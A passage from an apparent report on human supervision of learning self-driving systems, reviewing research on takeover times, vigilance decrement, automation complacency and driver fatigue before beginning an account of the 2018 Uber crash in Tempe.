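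### Why a better policy can be harder to supervise

The theorem treats $\kappa$ as a fixed limit. Koopman and Osyk, who expect supervision to get harder as the automation matures, add that the relationship is not a straight line. If the automation makes $F$ dangerous errors over some distance, the expected number that nobody corrects is

$$U = F \times \kappa(F)$$

Better software can make a supervised test more dangerous if the supervisor becomes less alert. Suppose an early version makes 100 dangerous errors over a certain distance, and the supervisor, kept alert by the frequent errors, misses 0.1% of them. On average, 0.1 errors go uncorrected. A later version makes only one error over the same distance, but the supervisor has grown used to good driving and misses 20% of errors. An average of 0.2 errors then go uncorrected, so the test is twice as dangerous even though the software makes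 99% fewer errors.

In general, cutting the error rate by some factor makes the test safer only if the miss probability rises by less than that factor. The miss probability cannot exceed 1, so a low enough error rate makes the test safer than it was at the start, even with the supervisor asleep. In the example, this happens once the software makes fewer than 0.1 errors over the distance. The dangerous period comes before that, when errors are too rare to keep a person alert but still common enough to hurt someone.

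Whether a given test programme has this dip, and how deep it is, are empirical questions that depend largely on how attention fades when people monitor automation. The dip could also occur because engineers presumably fix the obvious errors first, and those that remain may be harder to notice or leave less time to respond. If the remaining errors are mostly slow and mild, however, supervision could become easier. The kinds of failure therefore matter as well as their number, and Koopman and Osyk make the failure profile one of the conditions of their safety case.

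The participant in the HAIM-DRL experiment was in control for about a quarter of the steps in a session of little more than an hour. If Koopman and Osyk are right, a supervisor should do well under those conditions, but the collisions still happened. At a minimum, a fall in takeovers does not justify less supervision.

### Automatic limits beneath the human

The human supervisor doesn't have to be the only constraint on the policy. In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) describes a *doer/checker* design, in which a complicated, untrusted component drives and a simpler, separate one is responsible for safety. *Physical AI* (2026) likewise describes how a separate mechanism can keep a general-purpose policy within a narrower range of behaviour that engineers have validated.

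Even a crude limit can help a lot. In the lane example, capping sideways acceleration at 0.5 m/s² when the policy might otherwise reach 2 m/s² moves the latest successful takeover from 0.7 to 1.7 seconds. Such a cap requires only the car's speed and steering angle, so it would have been possible in a car with one camera and no obstacle detector. The 2018 trial had a similar limit, an automatic cut-off at 10 km/h. The software then handles errors too fast for a person, which leaves the person to catch those that develop slowly but take some understanding to recognise, such as driving into a street that the police have closed.

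More ambitious filters have more ways to fail. According to *Physical AI*, they need up-to-date estimates of the car's state, feasible corrections, enough lead time for sensing and switching, and rules for handing control back. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that the logic for handing over between redundant systems adds complexity and new failure modes. *UniIntervene++* (2026), a method for real-world reinforcement learning, has a second learning agent decide when and how to correct the first, with human takeover as a backup. This continues the idea of the Blocker, and the second agent may share the Blocker's weakness against errors it has never seen.

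Koopman and Osyk's argument also applies to the filter. If it quietly corrects most errors, the supervisor sees fewer of them and may watch less carefully. Suppose a filter catches 90% of dangerous errors. If the supervisor was missing 20% without it, the filter makes the test safer, since at most 10% of the errors can now get past both. But with an alert supervisor who was missing only 0.1%, the test becomes more dangerous if the filter makes them so much less attentive that they miss more than 1% of the errors it lets through. A cap on speed or steering carries less of this risk because it gives the supervisor more time without hiding the policy's mistakes.

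## Experiments on how fast people take over

In the lane-drift example, the driver had to begin correcting the milder steering error within 1.1 seconds and the sharper one within 0.7 seconds. Researchers have timed people taking over from automated cars in well over a hundred experiments, but most of the participants were ordinary drivers, and in most of the experiments the car signaled them to take over. Safety drivers are trained and often have to notice the problem unaided, so many of the published figures do not apply directly to them.

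### From noticing to steering

A driver who takes over has to notice that something is wrong, understand that the car will not deal with it, move hands and feet to the controls, and then steer or brake hard enough to change what the car does. Roughly,

$$\tau \approx t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{move}} + t_{\text{act}}$$

The steps can overlap. For example, a nervous driver may grip the wheel before knowing why. Keeping the hands just over the wheel eliminates most of $t_{\text{move}}$ but does little to shorten the first two steps.

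Experimenters also measure takeover time to different points. Some measure to when the driver switches the automation off. According to *Modeling driver behavior during automated vehicle platooning failures* (McDonald, Sarkar and colleagues, 2021), most measure to the first clear control input, defined as more than 10% of brake pedal travel or 2 degrees of steering. With a typical steering ratio of 15 to 1, turning the steering wheel 2 degrees gives the car in the lane example a sideways acceleration of about 0.16 m/s² at 50 km/h. The correction in that example assumed 3 m/s², which takes about 37 degrees. A driver could therefore record a fast takeover time and still leave the lane.

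A driver can also take control without knowing what is happening outside. *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022) describes an experiment on public roads in which 30 people each received four takeover requests. Everyone switched the automation off within ten seconds, but about 5% did so without first looking at the road ahead. Drivers usually looked down first at the instrument cluster, where the request appeared. They took up to 15 seconds to get back to watching the road as much as they did when driving manually.

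Takeover time can also fail to reflect the effect of distraction. McDonald and colleagues reviewed 83 takeover studies and found that a secondary task that isn't handheld adds little or nothing to takeover time but raises crash rates. Uber's operators had such a task because they used a tablet mounted on the dashboard. Measuring how quickly they first touched the brake might have shown no harm from it.

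### Takeovers that the car requests

The largest pooled result comes from *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies. The studies' mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds, according to the summary in *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022).

Much of that spread comes from how experimenters set up the task. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over faster when the situation was more urgent, when they had no handheld device or visual task, when they had already done a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. Blanco, Atwood and colleagues (2015), in *Human Factors Evaluation of Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts*, likewise found on test tracks that the most effective requests included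 a non-visual signal.

Long takeover times are easy to misread because people take longer when nothing is urgent. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton had 26 people resume control in a simulator when there was no danger, which took them between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The slowest presumably didn't need 25 seconds, but had no reason to hurry. McDonald and colleagues' review associates longer time budgets with gentler manoeuvres and fewer crashes.

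Slow responses matter more for safety than the average. In *Automation Aftereffects*, 17 drivers on a test track took an average of 2.9 seconds to switch the automation off after 4.5 minutes of automated driving, and 3.5 seconds after 14 minutes. Pipkorn and colleagues analysed the times on a logarithmic scale because a few slow responses skewed them. If the times follow a log-normal curve with the reported means and spreads, about one takeover in twenty would take longer than 4.1 seconds after the short drive and 5.7 seconds after the long one. These figures are extrapolated from only 17 people, but a test team that planned around the mean would clearly underestimate how long some takeovers take.

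The longer drive may not have made people less alert. Four drivers failed their first attempt to take over after it because they let go of two steering-wheel buttons too soon, and without those four the mean takeover time was 3.1 seconds. A safety driver who can switch the automation off by braking or steering avoids the problem with the buttons.

### Takeovers without a warning

The experiment that reveals the most about safety drivers took place on the AstaZero test track near Gothenburg, and Victor and colleagues reported it in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021), Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues used video of 76 of the drivers to time each stage of their response.

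Each participant sat at the wheel of a Volvo that followed another car at up to 70 km/h for half an hour. Participants believed they were supervising automation, but a person in the back seat was driving with hidden controls. The experimenters had told participants to watch the road and step in whenever necessary, and gave examples of things the car could not handle, including objects in the lane. Anyone who looked away too long or too often received a reminder.

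Then the car ahead swerved out of the lane and revealed a garbage bag or an inflatable car, about 3 seconds and 60 metres away. The drivers could have glimpsed the object from the top of a rise, about 11 seconds before reaching it, before the car ahead hid it again. The Volvo did not brake or give a warning.

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers, or 28%, hit the object. All but one of the 76 had their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds, including at least 20 of the 21 who crashed. None of the 21 braked, about a third never put a hand on the wheel, and about half never steered.

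| Group | Drivers | Hit the object |
|---|---|---|
| Required to keep hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Not required to | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Object was an inflatable car | 30 | 8 (27%) |
| Object was a garbage bag | 46 | 13 (28%) |
| Afterwards reported high trust that the car would cope | 46 | 21 (46%) |
| Reported medium or low trust | 30 | 0 |

Keeping hands on the wheel made no clear difference to the crash rate or to when people steered. Victor and colleagues concluded that the drivers who crashed had seen the object and expected the car to avoid it. In interviews, 95% of these drivers said so, even though the experimenters had told them otherwise. Sixty participants had classroom training on the system's limits instead of written instructions alone, but in the three groups made up entirely of such people, 12 of 45 drivers still hit the object.

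The timings fit this explanation. Drivers with high and low trust first showed surprise at about the same point, typically around 7.5 seconds before they reached the object. But the typical low-trust driver began to steer 1.9 seconds before, and the typical high-trust driver only 1.1 seconds before. In the sum above, most of the difference between the groups was in the time they took to understand that they had to act. At 70 km/h, 1.9 and 1.1 seconds correspond to 37 and 21 metres. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 24 metres to stop from that speed, so by the time the typical high-trust driver acted, braking alone could no longer have prevented a collision.

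The trust figures are weaker evidence than they look, because people rated their trust after the event. Someone who has just driven into a garbage bag has good reason to say they trusted the car too much. The timing of the ratings doesn't affect the crash count or the finding that nearly everyone was looking at the road.

Pipkorn and colleagues call the event a system limitation and use "silent failure" only for a system that doesn't work as designed. The two are the same to the person in the driver's seat, since in both cases the car is about to hit something and gives no warning.

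Pipkorn later ran the same event with a different kind of automation, which signalled the driver to take over either 9 or 18 seconds before the car would reach the object. Nobody hit it, either in these cars or in a comparison group with only adaptive cruise control, which controls speed but not steering. This doesn't isolate the effect of a warning, because the drivers who received one had switched the automation off and were driving by the time the object appeared. But people evidently could avoid the object when they knew they were responsible for steering.

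### An experiment with more alert drivers

McDonald and colleagues compared silent and announced failures in a study that the US Department of Transportation helped fund. Sixty-four people supervised a simulated car in a line of three vehicles at 65 mph, one second behind the vehicle ahead. After five miles, that vehicle either braked or changed lanes to reveal a stalled car. Half the participants got a visual and audible request to take over, and the other half got no request. Each participant did four drives.

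The median takeover time was longer without a warning in every condition, but the difference was not statistically significant. The urgency of the situation had a much larger effect. Conditions were much easier than in the Gothenburg experiment, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. The researchers had told participants to keep their hands on the wheel and stay focused on the drive, and they describe the outcome as a "best case scenario" for silent failures. Each drive also had a failure within the first five minutes, so by the second drive participants had good reason to expect one. The analysis excluded the 11 drives (of 256) that ended in a crash, which presumably include some of the slowest responses.

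For a safety driver, the two experiments may correspond to different stages of a test programme. The 2018 lane-following trial, with its frequent failures, is closer to McDonald and colleagues' simulator experiment. The other experiment, in which a single error followed half an hour of faultless driving, better resembles supervising a mature system, and more than a quarter of the ordinary drivers in it failed.

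A model that McDonald and colleagues fitted to the braking times suggests how expectation can cost time. As a car approaches an obstacle, the obstacle's image grows, an effect called *looming*. In the model, drivers respond to the difference $\varepsilon(t)$ between the looming they see and the looming they expect. Evidence $A$ that they need to brake builds up as

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,\varepsilon(t) - M + \nu(t)$$

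and they brake when $A$ reaches 1. Here $k$ sets how strongly the mismatch counts, $M$ is a constant and $\nu(t)$ is random noise. The best fit had $k = 7.7$ and $M = -0.3$, and it matched the observed times more closely than a simple reaction-time curve did.

When a stationary obstacle is five seconds away, its image grows by about 20% per second. If the model's driver expects none of that growth, and the mismatch between expected and actual growth stays constant, the driver brakes after about 0.5 seconds. If the driver expects half of it, because automation often approaches obstacles before slowing down, the mismatch halves and braking starts after about 0.9 seconds. These times are only illustrative, because the growth rate actually keeps increasing, but they show how someone can look straight at a hazard and still respond late. Such delays are also a reason to shift human corrections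 to an earlier start, as Ren and colleagues do.

By the same logic, knowing how a system fails should help. DeGuzman (2019), in *Driver Gaze Behaviour*, trained 16 people to recognise situations in which the automation would predictably fail. They put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner in those situations than when it failed unpredictably. A safety driver who knows the software has this advantage, at least until an update changes how it fails. A policy that is still learning may start to fail differently within a single session.

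People supervising a car tend to act later than they would if they were driving it. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* reports a simulator experiment in which drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later, and closer to a collision, with automation on than when driving manually. In manual driving, most responded proactively to the hazards.

### Simulators and test tracks

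Most takeover experiments use simulators, where crashes are harmless but drivers feel little or none of a real car's motion. Simulators may exaggerate the effects of automation. *Automation Aftereffects* cites a direct comparison by Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, in which people took an average of 1.4 seconds longer to take over in a simulator than on a real road. That is a large difference, since the average takeover time across the literature is under three seconds.

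The 17 drivers in *Automation Aftereffects* steered through a zone of traffic cones, once after driving manually and twice after automated driving. None crashed. After automated driving, they began to steer slightly earlier than in manual driving, and their peak accelerations were about 1.2 to 1.3 times as high. Two earlier simulator studies found larger increases, of 1.7 times and of two to three times, though they measured acceleration somewhat differently.

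The simulators probably do not explain all of this. In the earlier experiments, the request and the obstacle appeared together, so drivers had to find the wheel and pedals during the emergency. On the track, the request came five to seven seconds before the cones came into view. The track drivers had also practised the manoeuvre, and they drove at around 70 km/h, while speeds in the simulator studies were typically above 100 km/h. Pipkorn and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of the setting from the effect of the timing.

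Serious failures also occurred in real cars, when drivers on a track ran into the bag and the inflatable car. The reassuring track results come from tests in which the car requested the takeover in good time, and a safety driver cannot count on such a request.

### Reaction times of test drivers

The Chalmers researchers, who ran the Gothenburg experiments with Volvo, excluded professional test drivers from their later samples. The main figures on professional drivers come from the companies that employed them. In *Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Dixit, Chand and Nair analysed the disengagement reports that companies filed with California's DMV. The average reaction time was 0.83 seconds, and the distribution was similar across companies.

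The figure of 0.83 seconds is less than a third of the meta-analysis average. Part of the gap is surely real, because a test driver has hands near the wheel and a foot near the brake, and isn't playing a game. But there are reasons to think that 0.83 seconds is too short to cover the whole response to a dangerous error.

California asked companies for the time between the alert to the driver and when the driver took manual control. In a silent failure there is no alert, so the interval has no obvious start. A company could measure from when the driver touched the controls or when the software registered a fault, and either choice might leave out the time the driver spent noticing and understanding the failure. Errors that nobody caught would also be missing from the reports, as in Ren and colleagues' logs. The companies measured their own staff and reported the results to their regulator,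 which gave them little incentive to look for a longer figure.

A response of 0.83 seconds would be fast enough for the milder steering error in the lane example but too slow for the sharper one. With the milder error, the driver would have only about a quarter of a second to spare, and the reported figure may not include all the time needed to notice the error. The meta-analysis average of 2.72 seconds would be too slow for every case in the example's table, including the one at half speed.

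Neither number is a good estimate for a paid, trained and alert safety driver facing a silent failure. The average of 2.72 seconds is probably too pessimistic, because it includes people who were reading, playing games or holding a phone. Eriksson and Stanton's longest times are even less relevant. The California figure is plausible for an alert driver who responds to a clear signal with hands and feet in position. For a silent failure, it is closer to a lower limit. The team has to add the time its drivers take to notice the error and decide that the car will not correct it.

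The Gothenburg crash rate of 28% can't be applied directly to safety drivers either. The Gothenburg drivers met only one kind of event, after half an hour with a car that had made no mistakes, and they were not professionals whose job was to expect mistakes. The same mechanism probably affects safety drivers, because they also have to decide whether the car is about to act, and drivers learn to wait when a system usually brakes in time. Telling people about the system's limits was not enough to remove the problem.

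The finding about hands on the wheel also needs care, because it concerned a car that failed to avoid an object straight ahead. Pipkorn and colleagues note that a driver holding the wheel may counter a sudden wrong steering movement by reflex. They also cite an experiment by Llaneras and colleagues in which people handled a lane drift that came without warning better when the system made them take the wheel after they had ignored reminders to watch the road. A learned policy can make both kinds of error, so it still makes sense for a safety driver to keep hands at the wheel.

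Experience on the job may not make safety drivers take over faster. People get faster when they practise takeovers within an experiment, but Dixit and colleagues found that test drivers' reaction times in California grew longer as miles in automated mode accumulated, and attributed this to growing trust in the cars.

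## Experiments on attention that fades while monitoring automation

Dixit and colleagues attributed the slower reactions of California's test drivers to growing trust, which suggests automation complacency. The vigilance decrement can set in however much a driver trusts the system, and *passive fatigue* is the drowsiness and loss of alertness caused by having too little to do. People often confuse the three because they all lead to missed hazards, but they need different remedies. A talk about the system's limits might change a driver's belief that the car always brakes in time, but it won't keep a drowsy driver awake.

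The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a process because they consider human operators unreliable, then ask the same operators to watch the automation and step in when it fails. People are especially bad at this task. Bainbridge argued from vigilance research that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens.

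### The clock test

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators searched for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay and missed more of the signals on their screens as a flight went on. The operators were well trained and clearly motivated, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a 1993 book about tank crews and similar teams. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his clock test, published in 1948, people watched a pointer step around a dial for two hours and reported the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then declined more slowly. In many later experiments, the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15 minutes.

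*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review, reproduces results from three laboratories whose participants saw about 30 signals an hour. In one group, detection fell from about 85% of signals at first to about 75% by the end. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to slightly above 50%.

Those signals came every two minutes on average. If a car travels at 30 mph and makes one dangerous error every 1,000 miles, its safety driver faces one about every 33 hours, or a thousand times less often. But a car heading for a kerb is much easier to see than a double step on a dial. *Vigilance and Target Detection* notes that people detect stronger and longer-lasting signals more reliably, so the laboratory miss rates don't apply directly to driving.

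Mackworth also found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decrement, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Feedback is hard to provide in a test car because a driver who overlooks a harmless error rarely learns of it.

### Why people miss more errors when errors are rare

A safety driver can miss an error by not perceiving it, or by perceiving something odd and deciding that it isn't dangerous. Researchers separate these possibilities with *signal detection theory*. Suppose every ambiguous moment gives the driver an impression of danger that can be expressed as a number. In harmless moments the number varies around 0, and in dangerous ones around $d'$, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The driver takes over when the number exceeds a criterion $c$. The miss probability is then

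$$\kappa = \Phi(c - d')$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The quantity $d'$ is the driver's *sensitivity*, or ability to tell danger from harmless oddity.

A low criterion catches more errors but causes more unneeded takeovers. If a share $p$ of the ambiguous moments are dangerous, and a miss is $k$ times as bad as an unneeded takeover, the criterion with the lowest expected cost is

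$$c = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{1-p}{k\,p}$$

As $p$ falls, $c$ rises, so even a driver who sees as well as ever and weighs the odds correctly will miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer. The table assumes illustrative values of $d' = 3$ and $k = 100$.

| Share of ambiguous moments that are dangerous | Miss probability | Harmless moments that lead to a takeover | Missed errors per 10,000 ambiguous moments |
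|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7% | 6.7% | 6.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 23% | 1.2% | 2.3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 51% | 0.1% | 0.5 |

In this example the driver becomes nearly eight times as likely to miss any given error, but errors become a hundred times rarer, so the test still gets safer. Better software could make supervised testing more dangerous, as Koopman and Osyk's argument allows, only if the driver also paid less attention or became less sensitive to errors.

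Experiments support the link between how rare targets are and how well people detect them. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1969 study in which Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report when one disk was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2% to 36%. As that share increased, people reported more of the real targets and raised more false alarms, which fits a lower criterion for reporting a target.

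The cause of the decline over a watch is less clear. Mackworth and Taylor found a clear loss of sensitivity in 1963, but Baddeley and Colquhoun later found that sensitivity held steady while the criterion for reporting a signal became more cautious. Researchers still disagree about which matters more. People may also look away or think about something else for a while, which reduces both correct reports and false alarms. This is hard to distinguish statistically from a change in criterion combined with a loss of sensitivity.

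A company can make drivers less reluctant to take over by never criticising them for unneeded takeovers, but that won't help a driver whose mind is elsewhere. Early practice with frequent signals may help. Several experiments in *Vigilance and Target Detection* found that people who first practised with frequent signals later did better than people who had practised with rare ones, whether signals in the test were frequent or rare. A driver who starts on an error-prone version of a driving policy may therefore keep some advantage as the policy improves.

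Busy traffic does not reliably prevent the vigilance decrement. A safety driver on a city street has plenty to look at, but nearly all of it is harmless. People detect a smaller share of the signals they are watching for when events come faster, even if each event is just as likely to be a signal.

### Automation that is reliably imperfect

The first experiments to measure complacency by counting missed failures came from aviation research. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people complete four 30-minute sessions of a simple flight simulation. Participants did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the gauges and corrected malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunctions the automation missed. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and changed every ten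 minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants in the constant-reliability group were substantially worse at detecting automation failures than those in the variable-reliability group.

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, give an earlier and more detailed account of such an experiment, with 24 people. They programmed 16 malfunctions into every ten-minute block. The more reliable automation caught 14 and left two for the person, while the less reliable automation caught nine and left seven. The automation failed silently, leaving a green "OK" light on when it missed a malfunction, and the person had ten seconds to respond. After the fourth block, people whose automation varied in reliability were detecting more than 80% of the missed malfunctions, while detection stayed low among those whose automation had constant reliability.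 Both groups had done well when they monitored the gauges by hand. For the last 20 minutes the automation stopped working, and the constant-reliability group improved but never caught up.

The level of reliability made no difference within the constant group. People who had to catch seven malfunctions per block did no better than people who had to catch two. The experiment is therefore evidence that consistent automation leads to complacency, but not that rarer failures do. Even the more reliable version failed every five minutes on average, far too often for a mature driving system.

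Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, tested much more reliable automation. In one of two experiments, which also used a simulated aviation display and a manual flight task, people had to detect a single automation failure over three sessions. Bailey found that realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring, and that monitoring of highly reliable systems kept getting worse with experience. People trusted the automation more when it was more reliable, and their monitoring declined as their trust rose.

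These results suggest that supervising a driving policy as it learns gets harder towards the end of training. Early on, the policy is erratic and may return to earlier mistakes, which resembles the variable automation that kept people alert. Later, it drives well day after day, and the driver has more experience with it.

In a more encouraging result for safety drivers, Parasuraman and colleagues found in 1993 that people whose only task was watching the gauges detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. A safety driver who only has to watch may therefore be less prone to complacency than a pilot with three tasks. But Uber's operators also had to record events on a tablet, and the operator in Tempe repeatedly glanced away from the road.

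### Too little to do

Researchers deliberately produce passive fatigue by taking away other tasks, which leaves the driver with little to do. For *Predicting Driver Fatigue in Automated Driving with Explainability*, Zhou, Alsaid and colleagues (2021) put 20 people in a moving-base simulator at Ford for about 60 minutes of automated driving on a rural road. The drive had no hazards, other tasks or conversation. An eye tracker measured how much of each minute the eyelids covered more than 80% of the pupil, a standard sign of drowsiness. Some drivers became fatigued quickly. The study had no manual drive for comparison because its aim was to predict fatigue from signals such as heart rate and breathing.

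Zhou and colleagues review earlier work in which drivers showed signs of fatigue after 15, 20 and 42 minutes of automated driving. In one 60-participant study they cite, rested drivers in an automated car showed facial signs of fatigue 5 to 25 minutes earlier than sleep-deprived people driving manually.

The instructions given to drivers seem to matter. Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2023), in *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving*, recorded the brain activity of 23 people on a test track in Stuttgart. Each took three 17-minute rides at up to 50 km/h. They drove one manually. In another, they had to supervise the automation constantly and intervene if it failed, as with a Level 2 system. In the Level 3 ride, the experimenters told them the car would alert them in advance if they needed to take over.

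People rated themselves sleepier after the Level 3 ride than after manual driving, by 0.8 points on a nine-point scale, and their brain activity also suggested more drowsiness. The ride they had to supervise constantly didn't differ significantly from manual driving on either measure. That ride is closer to a safety driver's job, so supervising may delay fatigue. But 17 minutes is short, none of the participants had used an automated car before, and the novelty may have helped them stay awake. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* (2017) found signs of reduced attention in brain responses even during short drives.

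Conversation is a possible remedy for fading attention. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (Cockram, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested a voice assistant built on an OpenAI language model with 40 people in an automated Renault Zoe on a closed test track. After half an hour of more varied driving, the car drove seven identical three-minute laps. On the sixth, the assistant talked to 25 of the participants for two minutes, asking them what they could see or whether they had noticed any wildlife. The other 15 had no conversation.

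The two groups rated their sleepiness similarly before the chat. Afterwards, those who had talked to the assistant rated themselves significantly less sleepy than the control group. The second rating came about a minute after the conversation ended, so the experiment doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. Cockram and colleagues did not report whether the conversation improved hazard detection or takeovers. Some drivers found the assistant boring, and some thought it made it harder to focus on the road.

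Cockram and colleagues also cite a 30-minute experiment by Mahajan and colleagues, in which participants heard pre-recorded messages every three minutes. Participants were less sleepy and had no microsleeps, and in a follow-up they were 39% more likely to take over successfully. This is better evidence of a practical benefit, although it still concerns Level 3 automation, where the car alerts the driver to take over.

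### Hazards the car has not noticed

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, tested whether people monitoring an automated car show the vigilance decrement. Participants in a simulated drive watched for hazards that the automation might miss. They detected hazards less accurately and more slowly as the drive went on.

*Warning: automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (Rice University, 2019) describes a follow-up with 60 licensed drivers who did not need to touch the wheel or pedals. They had to spot vehicles that had stopped dangerously at junctions or were intruding into their lane. Over 40 minutes, their accuracy fell by 7% to 21%, according to Electronics360. The drivers also found the task demanding and stressful, which is evidence against the idea that they simply had too little to do.

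Researchers have proposed two explanations for the vigilance decrement. *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention* (2024) describes the view that too little work leaves people underaroused. The rival view is that continuous watching is hard work that wears people out. The remedy depends on which explanation applies, since conversation may help an underoccupied driver but add to the burden on a tired one. Both could also occur in the same person at different points in a shift.

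Not every driving experiment finds a clear decline. *Mind the road* (2025), another simulator study, found no overall change in response times to a hazard task over time, and no overall difference between manual and automated driving. Response times did rise slightly during automated driving, while they stayed fairly stable during manual driving. This effect is in the same direction as the one Greenlee and colleagues found, but much weaker.

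Simulator experiments need many hazards to measure a detection rate within 40 minutes, so participants know to expect more. Because real test drives have far fewer hazards, researchers studying them usually have to measure where drivers look instead of which hazards they miss.

Gerling Konrad and colleagues studied seven people who acted as safety drivers over 25 laps of an urban route in Sydney. At a busy T-junction, software compared the direction of the driver's head with the positions of pedestrians and vehicles that the car's sensors had detected. It classed all seven as attentive on the first lap, but four as having low attention on the second and three on the third. Only two people stayed in the attentive group on every lap.

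The quick change is striking, but the measure is crude. The camera tracked head movements rather than eye movements, and the software sorted the laps into two groups, but nobody independently checked what the drivers had noticed. Drivers may also need fewer head movements to understand a junction the second time they pass it. Gerling Konrad and colleagues attribute the change to growing confidence in the vehicle, which is plausible, but the data can't separate confidence from familiarity with the route.

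Google had seen more obvious inattention in the autumn of 2012, when its self-driving car project let employees from outside the team use automated Lexus cars on the motorway part of their commute. They had to promise in writing to pay constant attention, and they knew cameras were recording them. According to the project's monthly report for October 2015, one turned round and searched the back seat for a laptop while the car was doing 65 mph. In 2017 John Krafcik, chief executive of Waymo, which grew out of the project, said testers had also napped, put on make-up and used their phones.

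Google concluded that people trust the technology very quickly once they see it working, and decided to develop cars that don't need a human supervisor. The account doesn't report how many employees behaved this way or how often. The employees were also commuters trying out a convenience rather than staff whose job was to find faults. Still, clear instructions, a signed promise and a camera did not prevent this behavior.

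### The dispute over "complacency"

Some researchers think "complacency" is the wrong word. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004) that terms like it replace one label with another. Investigators who call an operator complacent for missing a failure, and then say complacency caused the miss, have explained nothing. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, in a 2000 passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, objected that using the term means blaming the operator for what may be poor system design.

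They also argued that infrequent checking can be sensible, because attention is limited and a person who has found an instrument reliable has good reason to look at something else. On this view, researchers should call people complacent only if they check less often than an ideal monitor would. The flight-simulation experiments are open to this criticism, because the experimenters told participants to focus on tracking and fuel while the automation handled the gauges, although participants also had to supervise the automation.

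For driving, the defence is weaker because hazards develop so fast. Suppose a driver glances at the road for an instant every $T$ seconds and must see an error within $w$ seconds to correct it. If $T$ is longer than $w$, the miss probability is about

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{w}{T}$$

In the flight simulation, $w$ was ten seconds, so a glance every ten seconds could catch every malfunction. With a one-second window, about what a moderate steering error allows, a driver who glances up every four seconds misses three errors in four. Sparse monitoring may still be rational for the driver, since constant watching is tiring and errors are rare, but pedestrians and other road users bear much of the harm from a missed error.

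In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey try to define complacency more fully. They describe it as a result of how people divide attention, shaped by the person, the situation and the automation. This answers part of the objection, because researchers can measure where someone looks before a failure and test whether it predicts a miss. It doesn't answer the complaint about blame. If a system reliably draws attention away from itself, a company that finds a safety driver complacent should also examine how it designed the job.

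### Trained staff and short shifts

Most participants in these experiments were ordinary drivers or volunteers at a computer. Safety drivers know that the car is experimental and can lose their jobs for not watching. These differences should help, but the wartime radar operators were also trained and motivated, and their detection still declined during a flight. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice doesn't remove it. Sharpe (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, goes further and argues that humans cannot sustain perfect attention. Even if that is right, a safety driver only needs a miss probability low enough for the particular test.

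Short shifts limit tiredness, but most of the vigilance decrement occurs within half an hour and passive fatigue can start after 15 minutes, so even a two-hour shift is long by laboratory standards. Frequent breaks look more useful. In a 1958 experiment described in *The vigilance decrement*, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in detection. Neither breaks nor shift limits do much about complacency, because a driver who has watched a car perform well for months still expects it to perform well after a break.

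The results apply least to early learning trials like the one in 2018, which had short runs and frequent failures. They apply much better to a driver in the third month of supervising a policy that makes one dangerous error every few weeks. None of the experiments measured how often a professional in that position misses the error. The laboratory miss rates of 25% or 50% are therefore not estimates of that driver's rate, but they make it unsafe to assume that it is close to zero.

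## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

The best-documented lapse by a professional safety driver happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. A Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, at 39 mph as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat and had spent most of the six seconds before the crash looking down.

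The crash is relevant to the learning trials because they relied on the same safeguard, a human safety driver. It is not evidence about reinforcement learning. Uber's developers used machine learning, but every Volvo in the fleet ran the same software that night, and nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the car varied its actions to find better ones.

One crash isn't enough to estimate the probability that an operator will miss a dangerous error, because nobody counted the ones that Uber's operators caught. But the car's logs and cameras recorded both the automation and the operator, so investigators could work out what each was doing at almost every moment.

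### Six seconds on Mill Avenue

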